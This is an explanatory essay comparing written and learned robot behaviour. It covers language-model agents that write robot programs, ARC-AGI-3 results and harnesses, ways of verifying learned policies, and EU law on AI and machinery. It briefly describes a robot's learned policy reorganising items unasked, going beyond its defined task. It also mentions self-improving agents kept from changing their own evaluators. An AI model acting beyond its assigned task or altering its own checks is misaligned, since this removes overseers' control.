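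The development histories are more informative about new behaviour. In the Tower of Hanoi task, the robot could not grasp some of the disks. With no person available to help, the agent developed a way of pushing those disks to where the gripper could reach them. It later used the same method in tic-tac-toe. In other cases, agents needed help from people. One agent succeeded more often in a simulated pick-up task after a person suggested a vision model it had overlooked, and another kept steering around a nonexistent contact until somebody intervened.

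The eighth task was plugging in an Ethernet cable. The scripted program failed in all four recorded attempts, while a version that queried GPT-6 Astra between stages succeeded in 10 of 17. If the scripted program had the same success rate, it would fail four times in a row only about 3% of the time, so the difference is probably real, though there were few attempts.

*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAX, a framework in which an agent explores a task on a robot and turns the decisions that worked into Python code. When the code meets a situation it cannot resolve, it raises an "Unsure" error, which returns control to the agent, and the agent can then act and revise the code. After one robot hit a cabinet, the agent added a check for free space before every rotation of the base. With more exploration, the code handles a growing share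 of the decisions and the robot needs the agent's model less often.

### When the adaptive part writes a script

Adaptive and scripted machines therefore need not be alternatives, because an adaptive system may work by writing scripts. A PyRUA-REAL program is as fixed during a run as one written by an engineer, but it changes after every failure over days of development. Gaines described an upper level that selects a control policy from a set. In these systems, the upper level writes the policy, and the set contains every program the model can write.

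| System | Fixed while the robot works | What can change in use | Language model needed at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1.5 | The weights | The demonstration and recent history in the input | No |
| RoboAda | The policy and the three hypotheses | The weight and fitted values of each hypothesis | No |
| RoboArchitect | The policy and the finished code | In most programs, a memory of earlier attempts | In some programs |
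| RoboScript | The skills and the Task Memory | The model's plan for the scene | About 55 calls per episode |
| PyRUA-REAL | The finished program | Sensor readings and actions | No |
| RAX | The language model's weights | The program, when it is unsure | Only when the program is unsure |

The sceptics about improvisation said that the inventive work happened in training, before the robot met the problem. With PyRUA-REAL, the agent searched for a way to move the disks on the robot that could not grasp them, responding to its failures, while the language model's weights stayed the same. Running the finished program later involves no improvisation, but the earlier search meets the condition that somebody or something worked out the response after the problem arose. The relation between the robot and the agent is then much like that between the building crew and its foreperson.

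Even these systems have parts that the model cannot change. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics* (2026), agents could rewrite nearly all of a robot's software over 123 rounds, but only humans could change the evaluators and tests. Samuel kept the weight on extra pieces constant in his checkers program for a similar reason. A fixed measure can still be wrong. In the tic-tac-toe task, the program rejected correct moves because its detector merged two touching rings, so the detector needed improving rather than the movement.

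### Games without instructions

A language model's training text contains many descriptions of stacking, folding and opening jars. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to exclude this advantage. It consists of turn-based grid games without instructions, so players have to discover the controls and the goal by acting. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, builds on Chollet's distinction between having a skill and acquiring one, and gives higher scores to players who need fewer actions. People can solve all of the games. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of ARC Prize's benchmark paper. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

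A harness is the code between the model and the game. It passes on each new picture of the grid, returns the model's move, and determines how much of the past the model receives with its next turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much this affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only past moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which condenses old messages into a summary instead of dropping them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

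The harness controls the history from which the model has to infer the rules. People remember their reasoning between moves, so the harness that preserves the model's reasoning is closer to the human test in that respect. With ARC Prize's standard harness, every model has only the notes it saves, which makes comparisons between companies fairer. Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% with that harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the other harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

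The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. But the title overstates the harness's role. Preserved reasoning and compaction brought GPT-5.6 Sol to 38.3% on the public games, far below Astra, and neither feature contains a solution to any game. They let a model keep what it has worked out, and Astra evidently worked out more. Strands Agents, which develops a harness, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its software, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. If the developer's figure is accurate, the standard test again understates what a model can learn with better tools.

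Astra also needed little experience. With the harness that preserves reasoning, it took fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It invented a compact notation for the state of a game and the moves it planned. In another experiment, ARC Prize let it run code, and Astra wrote separate tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a pathfinding program, then added rules for combat, a model of the moving patrols, and a program that compared its predictions with what happened.

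This result is the best evidence so far that a system with frozen weights can acquire new behaviour in use. The games came without rules or demonstrations. Astra already had general ideas such as objects, movement and obstacles, and it could program, so it could build hypotheses that nobody need have listed in advance. A score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for the test to measure further progress with that harness, for example by GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi, in *AI #197*, calls the latest frontier model.

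The games are easier than a workshop, however, because their rules are deterministic, their goals are closed, and the model receives an exact description of every cell. A robot's camera may give the wrong position for the plug, and the same push may move the plug differently the next time. Wang and colleagues cite a success rate of 22.48% for GPT-6 Astra working on its own on the RoboDojo tasks.

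## Whether it matters that rules are learned rather than written

People who certify or repair robots may care more about where a robot's rules came from than about whether it improvises. An engineer can read rules that another engineer wrote, but nobody can tell how a robot will behave by reading a file of learned weights. On this view, the real difference between scripted and adaptive machines is whether their rules were written or learned.

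### Listing, tracing and proving

Because the rules in the branching script for the block are written out, the engineer can list the arm's response to each of the four combinations of readings from its two light sensors. If the alarm sounds when there is a block on the table, she can trace the fault to the line that checks the second place and find that the sensor covers too small an area. She can also prove that no reading will make the program select a position that isn't above the table, because it contains only a handful of positions and all of them are above the table.

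A feedback controller has too many responses to list, but its formula still allows a proof. Suppose the camera measures the gap every T seconds, and the gripper keeps the same speed until the next measurement. Then

new gap = (1 − K · T) · old gap

and the gap shrinks towards zero whenever K · T is between 0 and 2. With K at 2 per second and 20 measurements a second, each interval removes 10% of the gap, whatever its size. One line of algebra covers more situations than anyone could test.

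With a learned policy, an engineer can save the camera image from just before a failure, run the network on it again, and find which parts of the image most affected the action. But she won't find a line of code to correct, because the action depends on hundreds of millions of weights. Most of these also contribute to other actions, so a change that fixes one failure can cause others. Zhou and colleagues studied a robot much as one would study an animal, by changing the scene and watching what it did. They found that its gripper was closing on a bottle that wasn't there.

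In the post that introduced GEN-1, Generalist calls emergent behaviours a strength when they help a robot recover, "but also at times a liability". Its examples are shaking a bag to seat an object, reorganising misplaced items and reaching for falling objects. Catching a falling phone may save it, but the same reflex is dangerous if the object is a knife or if somebody's hand is in the way. If an engineer had written the catching routine, they could delete it or disable it near people. When a network has learned the behaviour, its developers have to train it away, without being sure that it has gone in every situation, or block the movement from outside the network.

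### Surprises in written programs

Someone can read a program and still be unable to predict what it will do. Suppose the computer in the feedback example is busy with other work, which slows the camera to one measurement a second. K · T is now 2, so each new gap is the old one with its sign reversed, and the gripper swings from one side of the block to the other forever. If the camera slows further, each swing is wider than the one before. The engineer who chose K and the colleague who wrote the camera software may both have done their work correctly, and the fault appears only when the two programs share a computer.

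Size makes such surprises more likely. A program with fifty independent yes-or-no branches has about 10¹⁵ possible paths, and testing them all at a million a second would take more than 35 years. Even a very short program's behavior can be hard to prove. One such program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. Mathematicians tried for decades without success to prove that the program stops for every starting number. Turing had shown in 1936 that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

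Engineers avoid this difficulty by writing safety-critical programs in simple, restricted forms that they know how to analyse. The advantages of the script and the feedback controller come from that simplicity, and people can also write programs that lack it.

### Limits on a learned policy

Conversely, engineers can prove some limits for a learned policy without understanding its weights. Suppose a robot must stay inside a marked area. If it can brake at a rate a and is a distance d from the edge, it can still stop in time as long as its speed towards the edge is no more than

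v = √(2 · a · d)

If the robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared and is 25 centimetres from the edge of the area, its speed limit is 1 metre per second. A few lines of written code between the network and the motors can reduce any faster command to this speed, less a margin for reaction time. If the brakes work and the sensors measure d correctly, the robot then stays inside the area whatever the network outputs, though it can still put the block in the wrong bowl.

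Another method examines the network itself, by following ranges of numbers through it instead of single values. Take a tiny network that computes

u = 2 · max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

for an input x between −1 and 2. The first part lies between 0 and 4, and the amount subtracted lies between 0 and 1, so u must lie between −1 and 4. If the motor can safely take any command in that range, the network is safe for all these inputs, including those that nobody has tested. The true range is only 0 to 3. The calculation gives a wider one because it ignores the fact that both parts depend on the same x. In a deep network, this error can grow from layer to layer until the result is useless.

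It may also be impossible to state the property that matters. An engineer can write "the command stays below 4", but she cannot specify in numbers which camera images show a hand. A written controller that relies on a camera has the same problem.

When a robot's reliability can't be proved, repeated tests can put a statistical limit on its failure rate. If a robot fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. Generalist reports that GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without intervention, and folded T-shirts 86 times in a row. If each attempt is independent and every attempt without intervention succeeded, the failure rates are probably below about 0.17% and 3.5%. But the company chose which runs to show, and the limits apply only while the blocks, shirts and lighting stay similar.

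### A robot that stops when it is unsure

A robot can also reduce its risk by recognising situations it cannot handle. Technische Universität München's *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model that assesses whether it can do the task. If the model is uncertain, the robot stops and waits for a person. Ralf Römer, who developed the model with Angela Schoellig, then works through the unfamiliar movement with the robot and retrains the model on such cases. He says this reduces the amount of training by up to 20%. New skills go into separate adapters (additional sets of weights), so learning one skill does not make the robot worse at another.

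The university's announcement does not give the rate of missed or unnecessary stops, and both matter. Suppose a robot would fail in 10% of attempts if it never stopped. If it stops in time in 80% of those, but also stops in 5% of the attempts that would have succeeded, failures drop from 10% to 2% and somebody has to help in 12.5% of attempts. In the remaining failures the robot was confident and wrong, as a policy that reaches for an absent bottle may well be.

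The branching script also stops when it finds no block, but only because an engineer foresaw that case. A learned estimate of uncertainty, like the policy it monitors, may cover situations that nobody listed, but it comes with no proof that it will.

### Authored behaviours on humanoid robots

*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) gives evidence that written behaviour need not be rigid. It has that reputation because a simple script fails at the first mishap and is of no use for the next task. Calvert and colleagues at the research institute IHMC developed a system that lets an operator assemble behaviours from actions and conditions, and edit them while the software runs. Humanoid robots have used it to walk through doors and sort balls.

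The operator defines actions relative to objects, so a hand movement towards a door handle shifts with the handle. Conditions can check, for instance, whether an object is inside a region, and a "goto" instruction can send the robot back to an earlier step. Operators can use these to write recoveries. Calvert's evidence includes reactive door openings by two robots, Nadia and Alex. Operators can also mirror a behaviour from one side to the other, or insert it into a larger one.

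The dates of Calvert's tests roughly show how long new behaviours took. Alex's first door that opens towards the robot took from 20 to 24 January 2026. Calvert gives a single date in February for a door that opens the other way, and he wrote that behaviour from scratch. He also gives single dates in March for combining a door behaviour with carrying a bottle and for adapting to a break-room door. Extending a sorting task to two tables took two days in April. The dates do not show hours of work, but they suggest that written behaviour does not always have to start again from nothing.

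In all these cases, a person did the adapting. Calvert describes adaptability as a property of the operator and robot as a team, so the upper level in Gaines's scheme is a person. The short times also depended on more than a decade of earlier development, just as GEN-1's hour of robot data depended on half a million hours of recordings. Calvert's history of the software mentions a "crucial" bug fix as late as 2026, so this written system surprised its developers too.

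Part of the system is learned rather than written. It uses YOLO, a trained network, to detect objects, and an operator can use a language model to check whether a condition holds. A door behaviour can fail because the network doesn't detect the handle, even if a person wrote every step.

### Plans that use learned skills

Quartey (2026) aims for such a mixture in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, arguing that learned policies broaden what a robot can do but provide "weak guarantees about what will happen and why". Classical planning makes more of this explicit, because it describes each action by the conditions it requires and the effects it should have. To pick up a book, a robot needs a free gripper and a book within reach. Afterwards, it is holding the book, and the book is no longer on the table. A planner can check that every action in a sequence creates the conditions for the next, and that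 the route avoids a forbidden part of the room. The same descriptions still work if the request changes from a book to a book and a vase. However, engineers have traditionally had to write the skills and descriptions by hand for each setting.

The check applies to the descriptions of the steps, and a real step may not have its described effect. Suppose a plan has four steps: go to the table, pick up the book, go to the sofa and put the book down. If each step has its described effect 95% of the time, a plan that passes the check succeeds only about 81% of the time.

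Quartey developed PACTS, in which a learned skill generates both movements and predictions of its effects. The robot can use these predictions to monitor its progress and make a new plan if a step fails. Another system, LIMP, translates an instruction into explicit constraints, so a person can inspect how the robot has interpreted it. The predictions and translations come from learned models and can be wrong. An engineer can verify the plan that connects them, but only by assuming they are right.

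### Rules "defined solely by natural persons"

European law also has to separate learned from written behaviour, because the EU's AI Act of 2024 applies only to AI systems. It defines these as machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence their surroundings. Under this definition, they may also adapt after deployment.

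The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025) require inference but treat adaptiveness as optional. Their examples of AI include a robot arm that learned to grasp by reinforcement learning. They exclude systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", a phrase from the preamble to the EU's AI Act. Taken alone, this exclusion makes whether a system counts as AI depend on where its rules came from.

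The guidelines' examples do not follow that principle consistently. Expert systems count as AI, although human experts supplied their rules. The guidelines call early expert systems for medical diagnosis a prominent example, but later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". They list search among the techniques of AI, but exclude a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a predefined formula. Samuel's checkers program searched in much the same way but learned its weights from play, so it would probably count as AI. Yet some uses of linear regression do not count, although it also fits its numbers to data. The guidelines also treat long-established use as a possible sign that a system falls outside the definition.

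Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticised an earlier version of the guidelines for lacking an obvious logic and magnifying the Act's contradictions about human-written rules. The final version still has this problem. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act's definition of AI means. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the EU adopted in July 2026, left the definition unchanged. Its new list of AI types, for the bodies that assess products, again includes expert systems and search.

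### "Self-evolving behaviour"

Machines fall under a separate law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. Its test is whether a machine has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", not whether it contains AI. An independent body must assess any component with such behaviour that uses machine learning to ensure a safety function, such as stopping an arm when somebody comes near, and any safety system of this kind that a manufacturer builds into a machine. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirms that manufacturers cannot certify these products themselves. A network that only puts blocks into bowls does not need this assessment, because it has no safety function.

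The control system of any self-evolving machine with some autonomy must also not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Where relevant, the machine should communicate what it is going to do and why. A braking limit can enforce a movement space, but a defined task is harder to enforce. If GEN-1 starts to reorganise misplaced items without being asked, it may go beyond its task while staying within its movement space.

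The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that learned before it was sold and whose weights have been frozen since. Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, argues that it does, because the risks come from the nature of learned behaviour, regardless of when the learning took place. This is a reasonable argument about risk, though Intertek would gain business if regulators accepted it. The regulation's wording gives some support to the opposite reading. Manufacturers have to consider hazards that may arise during a machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen network has no such evolution.

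Official guidance had not resolved the question by November 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an expert group approved four chapters of the Commission's guide that month, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibrations. The editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI in safety functions, and the guide will not be binding. Under the Omnibus, the main requirements for high-risk AI in machines will move from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. They must apply by 2 August 2028, so manufacturers may have to work with an undefined term for a year and a half before the detailed rules apply.

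### The six designs under these definitions

The table applies both laws to the six ways of putting a block into a bowl. A court could decide the doubtful cases differently. The last two columns do not account for whether the machine performs a safety function.

| Design | Source of the rule | AI system under the AI Act | Self-evolving, if training before sale counts | Self-evolving, if only later change counts |
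|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed movement | Engineer | No | No | No |
| Script with a sensor branch | Engineer | No | No | No |
| Feedback controller | Engineer | Probably not | No | No |
| Adaptive controller | Engineer, except for the value of the gain | Probably not | Arguably | Arguably |
| Learned policy, frozen weights | Training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learning from a demonstration | Training and the demonstration | Yes | Yes | Arguably |

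The definitions differ most on the adaptive controller and the frozen policy. After a motor wears, the adaptive controller responds to the same gap with a stronger command. This matches the guidelines' description of adaptiveness, in which a changed system may give different results for the same inputs. Yet the AI Act probably does not cover the controller, because an engineer wrote the rule for changing the gain. A self-tuning regulator is closer to the Act's idea of inference, because it estimates a model of the machine from data. The frozen policy does not change, but it is clearly AI under the Act. For the robot with a demonstration, the answer again depends on whether the recording counts as part of the input.

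Programs that a language model writes, such as those of PyRUA-REAL, fit poorly within the AI Act's exclusion for human-written rules, because no natural person defined their rules. If an engineer wrote the same code by hand, the two programs would behave identically and be equally easy to check, but the Act might apply only to the one the model wrote.
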